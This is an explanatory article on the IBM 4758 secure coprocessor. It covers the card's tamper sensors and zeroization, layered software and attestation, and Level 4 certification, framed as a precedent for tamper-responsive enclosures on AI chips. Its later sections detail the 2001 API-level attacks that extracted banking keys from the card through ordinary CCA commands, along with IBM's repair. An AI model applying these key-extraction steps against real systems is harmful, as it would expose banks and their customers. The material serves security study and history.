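# The IBM 4758 secure coprocessor as a precedent for tamper-responsive AI hardware

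## What was the IBM 4758, and what problem did it solve?

The IBM 4758 was a programmable secure coprocessor, a small computer meant to run its software correctly and keep its secrets even when its holder attacks it physically. IBM sold it from August 1997 as a plug-in card for bank servers and similar machines. If the sensors in its package detected an attack, its circuits erased the keys inside. In November 1998 it became the first device to pass at Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, according to IBM's (2000) security policy for a later model. The card matters again because recent proposals would seal AI chips in similar packages so that their owners could not evade limits on their use.

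### The electronic wallet

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe the problem that they and their IBM colleagues set out to solve. Some computations must run on a distant machine, even though the person who holds that machine would gain by corrupting them. Their example is an electronic wallet that can pay another wallet directly, without a bank. Each wallet stores its balance and a private key that identifies it to other wallets. On an ordinary computer, the owner can copy the key and raise the balance.

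Encryption does not solve this problem. As Tygar and Yee pointed out in their work on electronic commerce, a computer has to decrypt a program to run it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. *Using a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Palmer and Weingart, 1998) describes a physical version of the attack, in which someone clips diagnostic equipment to a circuit board and records keys as they pass from main memory to an encryption chip. The possible attackers it lists include system administrators, who can copy any file under cover of making backups, contractors, who have less at stake than regular employees, and customers, who may want a "bottomless electronic wallet".

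Hiding the key and the balance solves only part of the problem. A cheat could run the wallet program on an exposed PC and convince others that it was running on sealed hardware, or buy a genuine sealed device and load an altered wallet onto it. Either trick allows unlimited counterfeiting. Smith and Weingart therefore wanted a place where a program could run and keep secrets safely, and a way for someone far away to distinguish that program on an intact device from an impostor.

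### Evidence, resistance, detection and response

Engineers use four terms for physical protection. Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves visible traces, and tamper resistance means that an attack is hard to carry out. Tamper detection means that the device senses an attack, and tamper response means that it then acts, usually by destroying its secrets.

Smith and Weingart had little faith in tamper evidence because they feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool a trained analyst. A customer unpacking a card probably lacks the forensic skill to inspect it, or may be the attacker, while a manufacturer with the skill may not want the liability for a wrong verdict. They also doubted that any affordable package could keep out a dedicated attacker through physical resistance alone. In the 4758, resistance served mainly to make detection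 reliable. Getting through the package was difficult enough that an attempt would disturb a mesh of fine conductors inside it, and the circuits would then erase the keys.

Cheaper hardware of the period did much less. A typical smart card, as Smith and colleagues describe it, had an 8-bit processor and 512 bytes of working memory, and it could not erase anything while an attacker kept it unpowered. Cryptographic accelerators, cards that speed up encryption, often had cases that were hard to pry open, but the cards seldom destroyed their keys if someone succeeded.

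### From Abyss to the bank server

Banks had relied on sealed boxes long before the 4758. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) traces them to standalone "security modules", which were little more than microprocessors in metal enclosures. Opening the lid cut the power and wiped the keys. Attackers could drill through the lid, so makers added photocells and tilt sensors, and later set the electronics in epoxy resin. But a person with a few minutes alone with the device could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and touch a probe to the wiring.

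IBM's own research started in 1983, according to *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor* (Weingart, 1999). *ABYSS* (White and Comerford, 1990) presents the first prototype, Abyss, as a way to protect commercial software from copying. A second prototype, Citadel, was a cryptographic coprocessor for workstations, and IBM also sold a cryptographic adapter, the 4755. Weingart writes that the earlier adapters had processors that were too weak, no hardware for RSA (the main public-key method of the time) and no good source of random numbers.

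The 4758 came about through a piece of luck inside IBM that *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) calls perhaps unrepeatable. The group that made IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), realised that its next product needed the properties that the researchers had been advocating. The group gave the researchers money and authority to build the device they wanted, provided that it could also serve as the next CCA product and meet the deadlines. The hardware design froze before the team had finished designing the security software.

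Banks were the obvious customers. IBM's general manual for the card (1999) lists the generation and checking of PINs for cash machines and shop terminals, the protection of signing keys at certification authorities (organisations that vouch for other people's keys), payment software, and postage metering. Postage metering is the closest of these to the electronic wallet, because the user stands to gain by tampering. According to IBM's 2004 data sheet, every family of IBM servers by then supported the card or offered its technology as an option. Most banking uses ran CCA, and Cambridge researchers later found a way to use its commands to extract keys without opening the package. Outside developers could also write their own programs, though Dyer and colleagues concede that a more familiar programming environment might have attracted more of them. The line continues with IBM's 4770, which still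 has a tamper-responding package and can convert more than 23,000 PINs a second.

### What was inside

Earlier security hardware mostly guarded keys. The 4758 had a general-purpose processor so that a whole program, such as the wallet, could run inside the sealed package. The first version, Model 1, had a 486 processor running at 66 MHz, roughly equivalent to an ordinary PC from a few years earlier. Model 2, which followed in 2000, ran at 99 MHz. The card also had an engine for DES, then the standard cipher, and another for the large-number arithmetic that RSA requires. Model 1 performed about 20 RSA operations a second with 1,024-bit keys, and Model 2 performed more than 200. A generator based on electronic noise supplied random numbers to make the card's keys hard to guess. Heat could not easily escape the sealed package, which limited how fast the components could run.

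Smith and Weingart divided the card's memory according to what an attack would do to it. The sizes below are those of Model 1.

| Memory | Size | Contents | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed RAM | 8 KB | Private keys, encryption keys, small critical values such as a balance | Erased |
| Working memory | 4 MB | Running programs and their data | Erased |
| Flash | 2 MB | Stored programs, and application data in encrypted form | Survives |

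Battery-backed RAM is memory that a battery powers when the host machine is off, so cutting its power erases it almost at once. Flash keeps its contents without power and is slow to erase. Dyer and colleagues reason that no tamper-responding device can guarantee enough power to erase flash during an attack, so designers must assume that anyone willing to destroy the card can read its flash. IBM's software therefore encrypted sensitive data before writing it to flash and kept the key in the battery-backed RAM. Erasing those few kilobytes of RAM made the megabytes of encrypted data in flash unreadable.

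### Four layers, four owners

The card's software had four layers, which started in order whenever the card reset. Layer 0 was a small, permanent program called Miniboot 0. Layer 1, Miniboot 1, was a larger program that IBM could update, and it controlled what software the card would accept. Layer 2 was the operating system, and Layer 3 was the application. Every card left the factory with only the two Miniboot layers, partly to satisfy US export rules and partly because each extra variant complicated manufacturing.

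Each layer had an owner. IBM owned the first two and could assign Layer 2 to another company, which could then assign Layer 3. Each owner had a private key for making digital signatures and a public key that anyone could use to check them. To install an update, the owner signed it with the private key and sent it over any network. Miniboot then checked the signature using the public key already on the card. This let a bank put its own program on a card without showing it to IBM.

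The owners did not have to trust one another. Whoever controls an operating system can read everything an application does, so a hostile update to the operating system in Layer 2 could steal the secrets of the application in Layer 3. The application's owner could choose in advance to accept Layer 2 updates always, never, or only with the owner's countersignature. If that choice did not allow an update, Miniboot still installed it but erased the application's secrets. Dyer and colleagues recall that several developers thought only one option was necessary but disagreed about which one.

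### The one-way locks

All this depended on Miniboot, and Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable software might "behave arbitrarily badly". Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in the operating system to read the card's private key. IBM then ships a repair, and the card returns a signed receipt for it. The receipt doesn't prove that the repair was installed, because the attacker could have signed it with the stolen key.

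IBM's designers considered having trusted code unlock the memory with a password, but rogue software might find the password. They also considered a circuit that would watch which instructions the processor was fetching, but judged it too hard to get right. They instead relied on the order in which software ran. A reset always forced the processor to begin with Miniboot 0, and control then passed only to less trusted software. A separate microcontroller therefore kept a counter, called the ratchet. A reset set it to zero, and software could raise it but never lower it. Each layer raised the ratchet before starting the next.

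The microcontroller opened or closed parts of memory according to the counter. It divided the protected part of the battery-backed RAM into pages numbered 0 to 3, and software running at ratchet level R could access page P only if R ≤ P. The card's main private key was in page 1. Miniboot 1 ran at level 1 and could use the key, but the operating system started at level 2, and from then on the lock blocked any request for that page before it reached the memory chip. The same mechanism made the stored programs read-only before the operating system started.

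The locks gave little protection between the operating system and the application above it. IBM therefore allowed only one application per card, so that a program that broke into the operating system had no other application to steal from. The card could return to a more trusted state only through a reset.

### How an outsider could check a card

Because later software could not access the key, a card could prove to strangers what it was. IBM called this outbound authentication, and engineers now usually call it remote attestation.

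In the last step of manufacturing, the card generated a key pair inside its sealed package from its own random numbers, stored the private key in battery-backed RAM and sent out only the public key. IBM's factory signed a certificate stating that this public key belonged to an intact card of a given type with a given version of Miniboot. A one-way switch then permanently disabled the factory commands. The tamper sensors had to stay on from then on, so a card that got too cold during shipping could wipe itself. Smith and Weingart accepted this risk because a card shipped with its sensors off might be modified before it reached its buyer.

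Smith (2000) describes the check in *Verifying Type and Configuration of an IBM 4758 Device*. The outsider sends the card a new number. Miniboot 1 returns a signed message containing that number, the card's type, and the owners and names of the software in Layers 2 and 3. Including the new number prevents the replay of an old answer. The outsider verifies the signature and follows the certificates back to IBM's root key. The type mattered because IBM sold a cheaper Model 13 with weaker protection, and had supplied one customer with a version whose description field included the words "NO TAMPER DETECTION".

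If a flawed version of Miniboot passed its private key to its replacement during a software update, nobody could distinguish the repaired version from the flawed one impersonating it. *Outbound authentication for programmable secure coprocessors* (Smith, 2004) describes how the old version instead generated a new key pair for its successor, signed a certificate naming both versions, and destroyed its own private key. Each update of Miniboot 1 therefore added a certificate to a chain, and a flawed version could not remove its own name from that chain.

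Smith also proved that a certificate chain has to carry this much information. Let D be the set of all software that could have subverted a program on a particular card, and let T be the set of software that an outsider trusts. The outsider should accept the program's key exactly when D ⊆ T. Suppose two cards have different histories that give them different sets, D₁ and D₂, but they present identical certificates. At least one set, say D₂, contains software that the other lacks. An outsider who trusts everything in D₁ but not everything in D₂ should accept the first card's key and reject the second's, but can't tell the cards apart by their certificates. To prevent such mistakes for every outsider, the certificates must differ whenever D differs.

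Model 1 applied the scheme only to Miniboot, and only while the card was starting up. From Model 2 on, applications could hold their own certified keys and use them while running. Hal Finney's digital token system, RPOW, relied on this. Finney had built it with IBM's free development tools, whose owner keys for Layer 3 were public, so anyone could have replaced the program on the card. According to the Nakamoto Institute's copy of the documentation, this did not expose the keys that signed the tokens, because keys of that type were lost when new software was loaded.

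### What one broken card gives away

Each card generated its device keys from its own random numbers, so one card's keys revealed nothing about another's, and IBM kept no database of keys that could be stolen. Someone who defeated one card's sensors would learn that card's secrets and could impersonate it. This is still serious for an electronic wallet, because a single stolen identity is enough to counterfeit money. Smith's 2004 paper adds that IBM could not in practice cancel a compromised card's certificate, because it did not track the cards or assume they could contact the factory.

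The separation also covered only the secrets that cards made for themselves. Smith and colleagues suggested storing the keys to encrypted backups in many coprocessors around the world, but a key shared in that way is only as safe as the weakest card holding it. IBM's signing key was another common point of failure, since whoever held it could certify fake cards. Smith and Weingart advised customers worried about this to issue a second set of certificates and write applications that accept only cards with both.

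## How did the card detect tampering and erase its secrets, and how well was this tested?

All of the 4758's software protections depended on the card erasing its secrets before an attacker could reach them. Smith and Weingart saw physical security as a race between defender and attacker, and wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists". They therefore layered their sensors and made the erasure so simple that little could stop it.

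### The package, from the inside out

IBM put the circuit board under an inner cover and wrapped both in the sensing mesh, a set of flexible sheets carrying fine conductors. It then embedded the wrapped block in potting, a resin that hardens, and enclosed it in a grounded metal shield. The block sat on a base card that plugged into the host computer.

According to the University of Cambridge account, the mesh had four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conductors. A circuit monitored them for breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and accidental contact between adjacent layers. An attacker had to get through each layer while the outer ones might still be live. If a skilled attacker had a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of passing each layer unnoticed, and the chances were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would get past all four. Independence is doubtful, because a tool that defeats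 one layer may well defeat the next.

The conductors' material mattered as much as the number of layers. An earlier IBM prototype, µABYSS, was wrapped in fine nichrome wire under the epoxy. For the 4758, IBM used non-metallic conductors, formed in a urethane sheet, and potted them in a chemically similar compound. This made the conductors hard to find, and anything that could remove the potting was very likely to damage them.

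An ordinary connector for power and data would have left a hole in the mesh, so IBM folded the sheets around the block like gift wrap and brought a thin, flat cable out between the folds. It kept the batteries outside the mesh, where a technician could replace them without opening it. According to *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005), this was an improvement because earlier bank modules needed a maintenance visit every year or two for a new battery, and a dishonest technician could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

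The metal shield reduced the radio signals that leak from any working computer, and a filter on the power supply smoothed the current the card drew. Both made it harder to deduce keys from outside the package. In power analysis, for instance, an attacker measures small variations in a chip's current while it encrypts and uses statistics to work out the key. Anderson and colleagues note that a full-size module, unlike a smart card, has room for large capacitors to hide these variations.

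### Why a broken seal was not enough

A simpler package could have recorded an attack without reacting to it. Smith and Weingart argued against this, partly because they feared a skilled attacker might reassemble a card perfectly. They also considered applications whose users were far apart and had no trusted witness at each other's sites. For example, the owner of one electronic wallet cannot inspect the case of another before accepting its money. They argued that even the strongest seal is ineffective without a good procedure for checking it.

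A device whose main job is to keep keys secret has to respond during an attack, because an inspector who finds a broken seal days later cannot make a copied key secret again.

### Erasing the memory without software

Engineers call the rapid erasure of secret keys and data zeroization. In the 4758, the tamper circuit carried it out in hardware:

- It disconnected the battery-backed RAM from its supply and shorted the memory's power connection to ground.
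- It put the memory's data, address and control lines into a high-impedance state, which in effect disconnected them. Current entering through those lines could otherwise have kept the memory alive.
- It held the rest of the card in reset, so that the processor could not run.

Erasing the keys by cutting the power requires far less to go right than having the processor overwrite them. Overwriting would have required a working processor and, as with erasing flash, a supply of power. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes that supply as very difficult to guarantee.

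The battery that preserved the card's memory also powered the tamper circuit, so the sensors stayed on even when the card was outside a host computer. Weingart lists the "battery budget" among the main constraints on the design. A low battery triggered a warning, and the card treated a failed battery as tampering.

### Memory that does not forget

Shorting the power connection may not erase the type of memory IBM used if the memory is very cold. According to the Cambridge account, data can survive for many minutes below about −20 °C, long enough for an attacker who has frozen the card to cut through the package. IBM added a temperature sensor that triggered erasure before the memory became cold enough for this attack to work.

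Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays, can also make the memory retain its data, so the card had a radiation sensor that triggered the same response.

If a memory cell holds the same value for long enough, the value can leave a physical imprint that an attacker may recover after the power is gone. A card in a bank might keep one key for years. To counter this, IBM's software periodically changed each stored 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0, so that no cell held one value indefinitely.

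Attackers can also try to make the processor malfunction. Anderson and colleagues report that doubling the clock frequency of some processors for a few microseconds caused individual instructions to fail. A well-timed fault could make a processor skip the step that rejects a wrong password. The 4758 generated its own internal clock signals, so missing, extra or badly timed pulses from outside did not reach its processor.

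The circuits had two kinds of limit for voltage and temperature, so that some abnormal conditions only stopped the processor while others caused the card to erase its secrets. Both were needed because some abnormal readings are routine. Supply voltage falls through the unsafe range every time someone switches off the host computer, and a card that treated this as an attack would erase its secrets the first time it happened.

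| Condition | Card waits in reset | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | Below the processor's operating level | Above the upper limit for correct operation |
| High temperature | Between the operating limit and the storage limit | Above the storage limit |
| Low temperature | No separate reset range described | Below a preset level |
| Radiation | No | At significant levels |
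| Battery | No; a low battery gives a warning | When the battery fails |

### The cost of a false alarm

The temperature sensor could not distinguish a cold warehouse from an attacker's freezing equipment, so cold storage or shipping could wipe an intact card. A mishandled battery change could also wipe it. The circuit had to erase the secrets before an attack could be confirmed, since by then the attacker might already have them.

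The manufacturer would like to load new keys into a wiped card and return it to service, but the erased secrets had been the only reliable sign that the card was genuine. An attacker could trigger the sensors, open the package, replace the flash chips, rebuild the card and send it in, claiming that it had got too cold during delivery. Smith and Weingart call the problem "basically unsolvable". A dedicated attacker can examine, and therefore copy, every part of a wiped card.

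The designers came up with a compromise called revival. One component would contain identifying secrets that survived an alarm, and a trusted authority could use these to check a wiped card. The check was weak, because an attacker could take a card apart, extract the surviving secrets and build a fake that passed. Revival therefore destroyed any remaining secrets and left the card without a certified key. To prove its identity again, the card needed a new certificate from the factory's certification authority. That certificate could show that the card had been revived, so that outsiders could decide whether to trust it.

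IBM's support team decided not to revive wiped cards for customers, because the cards were difficult to check and a mistake could be harmful. A customer could therefore lose the hardware as well as the keys to a false alarm. More sensitive sensors would make this happen more often, and no later inspection could reverse the loss.

### What Level 4 required

IBM wanted an outside test because a manufacturer's confidence in its own package is limited evidence. FIPS 140-1 was the natural choice because people who discussed secure hardware usually cited it. Any company could claim "compliance" with the standard without outside scrutiny, but "validation" required tests by an independent laboratory and then a review by the US and Canadian governments. A device's overall rating was the lowest it received on any of the criteria.

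Level 1 required some assurance about the design but no physical security. Level 2 added basic physical protection, such as tamper evidence, and some limits on how the device handled secrets. Level 3 was meant to require substantial physical security, stricter handling of secrets and a review of the software. In practice, according to Smith and colleagues, potting a device might satisfy the physical requirements. At Level 4, the device had to withstand any physical attack the laboratory attempted, and its maker had to supply a mathematical model of the software with a formal proof of its security.

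The laboratory's attacks were open-ended, so the IBM team could not prepare for a fixed list. The hardest question was how small a hole the mesh had to detect. Taken literally, the standard required the device to detect every hole, but no one could build or test such a device. The team negotiated with the laboratory and NIST, the US standards agency, until they agreed on a specification based on the best drilling and probing technology of the time. The 1999 paper does not give the size. Passing the test therefore meant that the laboratory had found no way in within the agreed limits using the methods of the late 1990s, which did not rule out an attack through a smaller hole.

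The team built environmental sensors and protective circuits into the card and had to prove to the laboratory that they worked. Instead of building such circuits, a maker could test a device exhaustively under abnormal conditions, but the team judged this impractical for anything with more than one complex component. The team also found that making the package in quantity was at least as complex a problem as designing it. Weingart recalls that older mesh designs were either not good enough or impossible to manufacture.

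### The proof and the paperwork

For the software, the team first described Miniboot in detailed flowcharts. They turned these into a mathematical model and wrote down the security properties that had to remain true. They then used ACL2, a program that constructs and checks logical proofs, to show that these properties held. One property was that an intact card could always prove that it was genuine and doing the right thing.

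A proof by hand would have been easier and would have satisfied the standard. But the team had designed the system by hand and already thought it looked correct, so it wanted a check that did not depend on the same human judgement.

The model had to include power cuts, flash failures and the tamper response itself, any of which could interrupt the software partway through a task. A card might briefly be in a bad state, for example after losing power during an update, so proving it secure meant showing that it would reach a good state before anyone, including a hostile program already loaded on it, could take advantage.

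The team succeeded in proving the model secure and found many redundant security checks in the process. People still had to connect the model to the running code by comparing flowcharts with source code. To make that comparison easier, the team reworked both until the model closely followed the flowcharts. The team estimated that the formal work on the software alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. The full documentation approached 1,000 pages.

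NIST's *Certificate #35* (1998) confirms that the first Level 4 validation was on 25 November 1998. The certificate covers the hardware and the two Miniboot layers, so it excludes the banking software that most customers ran.

### The team's complaints, and "Level 3½"

After the card passed validation, Smith and colleagues, one of whom had helped draft the standard, published a long list of things they would change about the process. The team had lost about a month, for example, to avoidable problems in the tests of cryptographic algorithms, including one failure caused by typographical errors in the data format. It also had to add a serial port for loading unencrypted keys, which its design did not need.

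Other criticisms concerned how much a FIPS 140-1 certificate proved. The standard called for open-ended attacks on hardware but not on software, so a laboratory did not have to try malformed commands or badly timed power failures. The team submitted its own analysis of such attacks anyway. The standard also did not clearly cover power analysis, which was already well known. It assessed a card's design but did not address how buyers could confirm that the card they received still matched it. IBM had addressed this with factory certificates, but another maker could have reached Level 4 without doing so.

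The team also wanted the next version of the standard to state the largest permissible undetected hole, so that future applicants would not have to negotiate it. It also proposed a new "Level 3½" between a potted box and a nearly impenetrable one. Level 3½ would require a device to detect holes roughly 10 to 100 times the size specified for Level 4, with much less demanding tests. This would suit applications of low or moderate value that could not justify the cost of Level 4. Alternatively, the team suggested raising Level 3 to the same requirements.

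IBM soon had a product that resembled this idea, the cheaper Model 13. A certificate record held by Cryptsoft shows that the Model 13 passed at Level 3 overall on 29 November 1999. It met the Level 3 physical requirements, also had environmental protection, and reached Level 4 in several other areas.

### Certificates in 2026

IBM continued to submit its later cards for testing at the highest level. The 4765 passed in February 2011, according to Cryptsoft. The 4769 passed in November 2021, according to *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, an entry in sec-certs' database of security certificates. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) dates the current 4770's validation to 18 August 2023. All three passed under FIPS 140-2, which had replaced the original standard.

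The 4769 and 4770 certificates were due to stay active until 21 September 2026. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list the next day, whatever their level. The change reflects the age of the standard and does not imply a new weakness in the cards. NIST still supports buying and using them for existing systems, and describes the technical differences between FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 as mostly minor.

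New Level 4 certificates must now be issued under FIPS 140-3. On 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT list*, which covers products still being tested in laboratories, included two IBM storage modules but no IBM coprocessor and nothing from Private Machines, the other company with recent Level 4 devices. A product leaves this list when its laboratory submits a report, so a card missing from it could already be under government review or have passed.

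### The record of physical attacks

Nobody has publicly reported a physical break of the 4758 or its successors. The Cambridge researchers, who were looking for ways to extract the 4758's keys, wrote in 2001 that they knew of no physical attack. In *Part II*, a 2025 technical report on sealing AI chips in protective enclosures, Petrie and Aarne count four Level 4 devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines and state that nobody has publicly broken them.

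That is a good record for a product line that began in 1997, but it is hard to know how much effort went into attacking it. Anderson and colleagues recall that smart cards were poorly protected for years without attracting many serious attackers. Then pay-television companies began to use them, which gave pirates a reason to invest in attacks. The 4758 mostly held keys for banks, which wanted to protect those keys and could guard the machines containing them. An outsider needed time alone with a card, and a failed attempt would wipe it. An intelligence agency that succeeded would have had a strong reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cite no case and say that the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

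In a footnote to their report's passage on Level 4 devices, they write that "an older IBM cryptographic coprocessor was broken", citing *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (reference 39). The 4758 was indeed broken, but the attack went through the banking software's commands and left the package closed. The footnote is therefore consistent with the same Cambridge work's report of no known physical attack.

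## How were keys extracted without opening the card?

In 2001, the Cambridge researchers extracted keys from a 4758 running CCA, IBM's banking software, by sending it ordinary commands as an authorised user. These commands did not trigger the card's sensors.

Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, describe attacks made through a device's API, the set of commands it accepts from its host computer. Each command may be harmless alone, and the device may carry it out exactly as the manual specifies. But the attacker chooses the commands' order and inputs, and some sequences produce results that the designers meant to prevent.

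The simplest example involves an older bank device, the Visa Security Module. To set up a key for a cash machine, the module generated two random shares and combined them by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The module returned each share to the bank's computer in encrypted form, so a programmer there could not read it. However, the programmer could submit the same encrypted share twice. Any string XORed with itself is all zeros, so the module would produce a cash-machine key whose value the programmer knew. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key under any cash-machine key. The programmer could use it to get the PIN key encrypted under the known key, decrypt it on a home computer and work out any customer's PIN.

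### Keys outside the card

CCA had about 150 commands, partly because it had to work with IBM's older devices and do much of what the Visa module did. It kept nearly all of a bank's keys on the host computer, encrypted under a master key that never left the card. To use a key, a program sent the encrypted version to the card with a command.

The card therefore had to distinguish keys by purpose. According to the University of Cambridge account, most banks calculated a customer's original PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret PIN derivation key. They kept the first four characters of the result and changed any letters to digits, so a result beginning F32C gave the PIN 5322. CCA let users encrypt whatever they liked with a data key, which protected ordinary messages, but not with a PIN derivation key. Anyone who could relabel a PIN derivation key as a data key could use the standard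 encryption command to turn account numbers into PINs.

CCA recorded a key's type in a control vector, a public string that specified the key's permitted uses. The card XORed this string with the master key and used the result to encrypt the key. If someone later claimed a different type, the card would XOR the wrong string with the master key, and decryption would produce garbage.

Keys travelling between banks had the same protection, except that a transport key replaced the master key. The transport key had to reach the other bank unencrypted, so the sender split it into shares and gave them to separate couriers. Security officers at the destination typed in the shares, and the card XORed them together. No officer could work out the key from one share.

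Splitting the key into more shares gave less protection than it seemed to. CCA used the same command for every share after the first, so the officer with permission to enter the first share needed only one accomplice to load a key of their choice.

### Changing a key's type

An officer holding one share of the transport key could change the key without learning it. Flipping a bit in one share flips the same bit in the combined key, so the officer could load a transport key that differed from the real one in whichever bits they chose.

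Bond (2001) showed in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* how this defeated the control vectors. For a four-bit example (real keys are much longer), suppose the transport key is 1010 and the control vector for a PIN derivation key is 0011. The sending card XORs them to get 1001 and encrypts the PIN derivation key under that value.

A dishonest officer at the receiving bank wants the card to accept a key with control vector 0011 as a data key, whose control vector is 0101. The difference between the two vectors is 0011 XOR 0101, or 0110. The officer XORs 0110 into one share of the transport key, which changes that key from 1010 to 1100.

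| | Transport key | Claimed type | Value used to decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest import | 1010 | 0011 (PIN derivation key) | 1001 |
| Altered import | 1100 | 0101 (data key) | 1001 |

Both rows end in the same value, so the card decrypts the key correctly but stores it under the wrong type. This works for any transport key K, because (K ⊕ old ⊕ new) ⊕ new = K ⊕ old, where ⊕ means XOR. The officer needs to know only the two control vectors, which are public.

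IBM's manual described a similar method as a way to import keys from older products with simpler type systems. Bond notes that it can be hard to tell whether such an opportunity is "a bug or a feature". At first the attack threatened only keys arriving from another device, but Bond extended it to keys already in use by exporting them and reimporting them under a new type.

After seeing an early draft of the Cambridge work, IBM suggested that banks test keys when importing them. The sending bank could supply a check value, which an altered transport key would not match. Bond and Anderson replied that the protection depended on who tested the key. If the officer who entered the last share did the test, that officer could approve an altered key. If every user had to test a key before using it, any user could conspire with any shareholder, so adding people would weaken the system. The last officer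 could also make two versions of the key, pass on the real one for testing and keep the altered one for the attack.

They argued that the card should keep a new key inside until someone supplied the correct check value, as the Visa module did. Bond also proposed the more basic change of combining keys and control vectors with a one-way function instead of XOR, so that an attacker could not calculate how to alter a transport key to match a different type.

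### Searching for half a key

Bond found another flaw in how CCA handled triple DES, a stronger form of the DES cipher. A DES key has 56 bits, so finding one by brute force takes about 2^55 attempts on average. CCA's triple-DES keys consisted of two DES keys, or halves. The card encrypted with the left half, decrypted with the right and encrypted again with the left. Searching for both halves together would take up to 2^112 attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

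CCA recorded whether each half of a key was a left or a right half, but not which two halves belonged together. An attacker could replace one half of an unknown key with a half they already knew, then search for the other half. Finding the two halves separately takes at most 2 × 2^56, or 2^57, attempts.

An attacker could obtain the first known half through a feature meant for compatibility with older equipment. If both halves of a triple-DES key are the same, the decryption step in triple-DES cancels one of the encryption steps, and the key works like a single DES key. CCA let users generate such keys, known as replicate keys, and swap their halves with those of other keys. An attacker who discovered two replicate keys could swap their halves to make a full triple-DES key of known value. If that key had permission to export others, the card would encrypt the bank's secret keys under it,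 and the attacker could decrypt them.

A search of 2^55 attempts was still too slow for one person with a home computer. But any key of the right type would do, and CCA did not limit how many a user could generate. The attacker could have the card create 65,536 (2^16) unknown keys and encrypt the same test value under each. A computer outside the card would then encrypt that value under one trial key after another and look up each result in the list of the card's results. Each trial checked all 65,536 keys at once with almost no extra work, which reduced the search to about 2^39 attempts (2^55 divided by 2^16). Bond's estimate is 2^40 because it starts from all 2^56 possible keys.

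### The $995 demonstration

*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond carried out the attack on a real 4758 in a simulated bank. The original plan required three sessions of unauthorised access, separated by searches lasting from a week to a month, because each stage depended on a key found in the previous one. This would have been risky in practice because banks keep extensive logs and make staff take uninterrupted holidays, so the attacker might be caught between sessions.

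They removed the delay by using related keys. They XORed one unknown value with each number from 0 to 16,383, which gave 16,384 keys with known differences. Finding any one key would reveal all the others, so they could choose one in advance and use it for the next stage before they knew its value. All the work on the card then fitted into one session, which took 10 minutes according to their paper and about 20 according to the University of Cambridge account.

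The search ran outside the card. Bond had expected a home computer to find a key in a few days, but tests showed that a typical 800 MHz machine would need about 20 days to find any one of 65,536 keys. Clayton and Bond instead used a $995 circuit board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. It tested about 33 million keys a second. With average luck, it would have needed 34.6 years to find a particular DES key, but only 25.4 hours to find any one of 16,384. The attack required two such searches, or about 51 hours. The two full runs in 2001 were luckier, taking about 27 and 32 hours of searching.

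The attacker needed access to the card and had to be an insider or have an insider's password. The University of Cambridge account lists the necessary CCA permissions as combining key parts, generating replicate keys, encrypting data and exporting keys. It estimates that three or four people in a bank would have these permissions. Any one of them could steal every key marked as exportable without an accomplice. A single PIN derivation key covered tens of thousands of accounts. Asking customers to choose new PINs would not have helped, because the bank stored only the difference between a chosen PIN and the original, and did not keep it secret.

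Carrying out the attack also exposed faults that analysis on paper had missed. Clayton and Bond found that the command for combining key parts had its own version of the key-half flaw. IBM then discovered that its code did not enforce CCA's written rule against using a replicate key to export a full triple-DES key. The researchers therefore had not needed to build a full key.

### IBM's replies and the repair

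The researchers published their work on 8 November 2001. They wrote that they had told IBM's CCA team about this type of attack almost a year earlier, and that the September 2001 manual showed no sign of a fix. IBM answered that the method would be "infeasible in realistic system implementations", because a bank following standard practice would not let an insider run any program and copy out the results. It advised customers to disable the command for combining key parts and to send transport keys using public-key encryption instead.

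APACS, the trade body for UK banks, said that the 4758 was no longer in use and that banks now generated PINs at random. According to the University of Cambridge account, the claim that the 4758 was out of use puzzled the researchers, because people usually regarded it as the state of the art. They also pointed out that the attack could steal other keys, such as those protecting data sent between machines.

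IBM was right that good procedures could stop the attack, and there is no public evidence that a criminal ever used it. IBM's Todd Arnold (2002) wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that nobody had reported such an attack. But CCA was supposed to stop one dishonest insider from stealing keys. If a bank has to rely on supervision and locked rooms for that, the sealed card provides much less of the protection the bank bought it for.

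IBM released a repaired version, CCA 2.41, on 5 February 2002. It prevented the person who checked a completed key from changing it. It also stopped replicate keys from exporting full triple-DES keys and prevented users from converting one kind into the other during import. Clayton and Bond confirmed that their attack no longer worked. However, IBM included settings to turn the fixes off for customers who wanted to upgrade for other reasons, so a bank running version 2.41 was not necessarily protected.

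### Two more commands

CCA later gained two commands for sending keys and PINs securely to smart bank cards. Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, found that both could expose the secrets they were meant to protect. The user supplied a message template and specified where the 4758 should insert the secret before encrypting the whole message.

Encryption worked on blocks of eight bytes. A user could write any text into the template, have the secret inserted at the end and discard the last encrypted block. This left a valid encryption of the chosen text, which the user could send to a smart card as a forged message.

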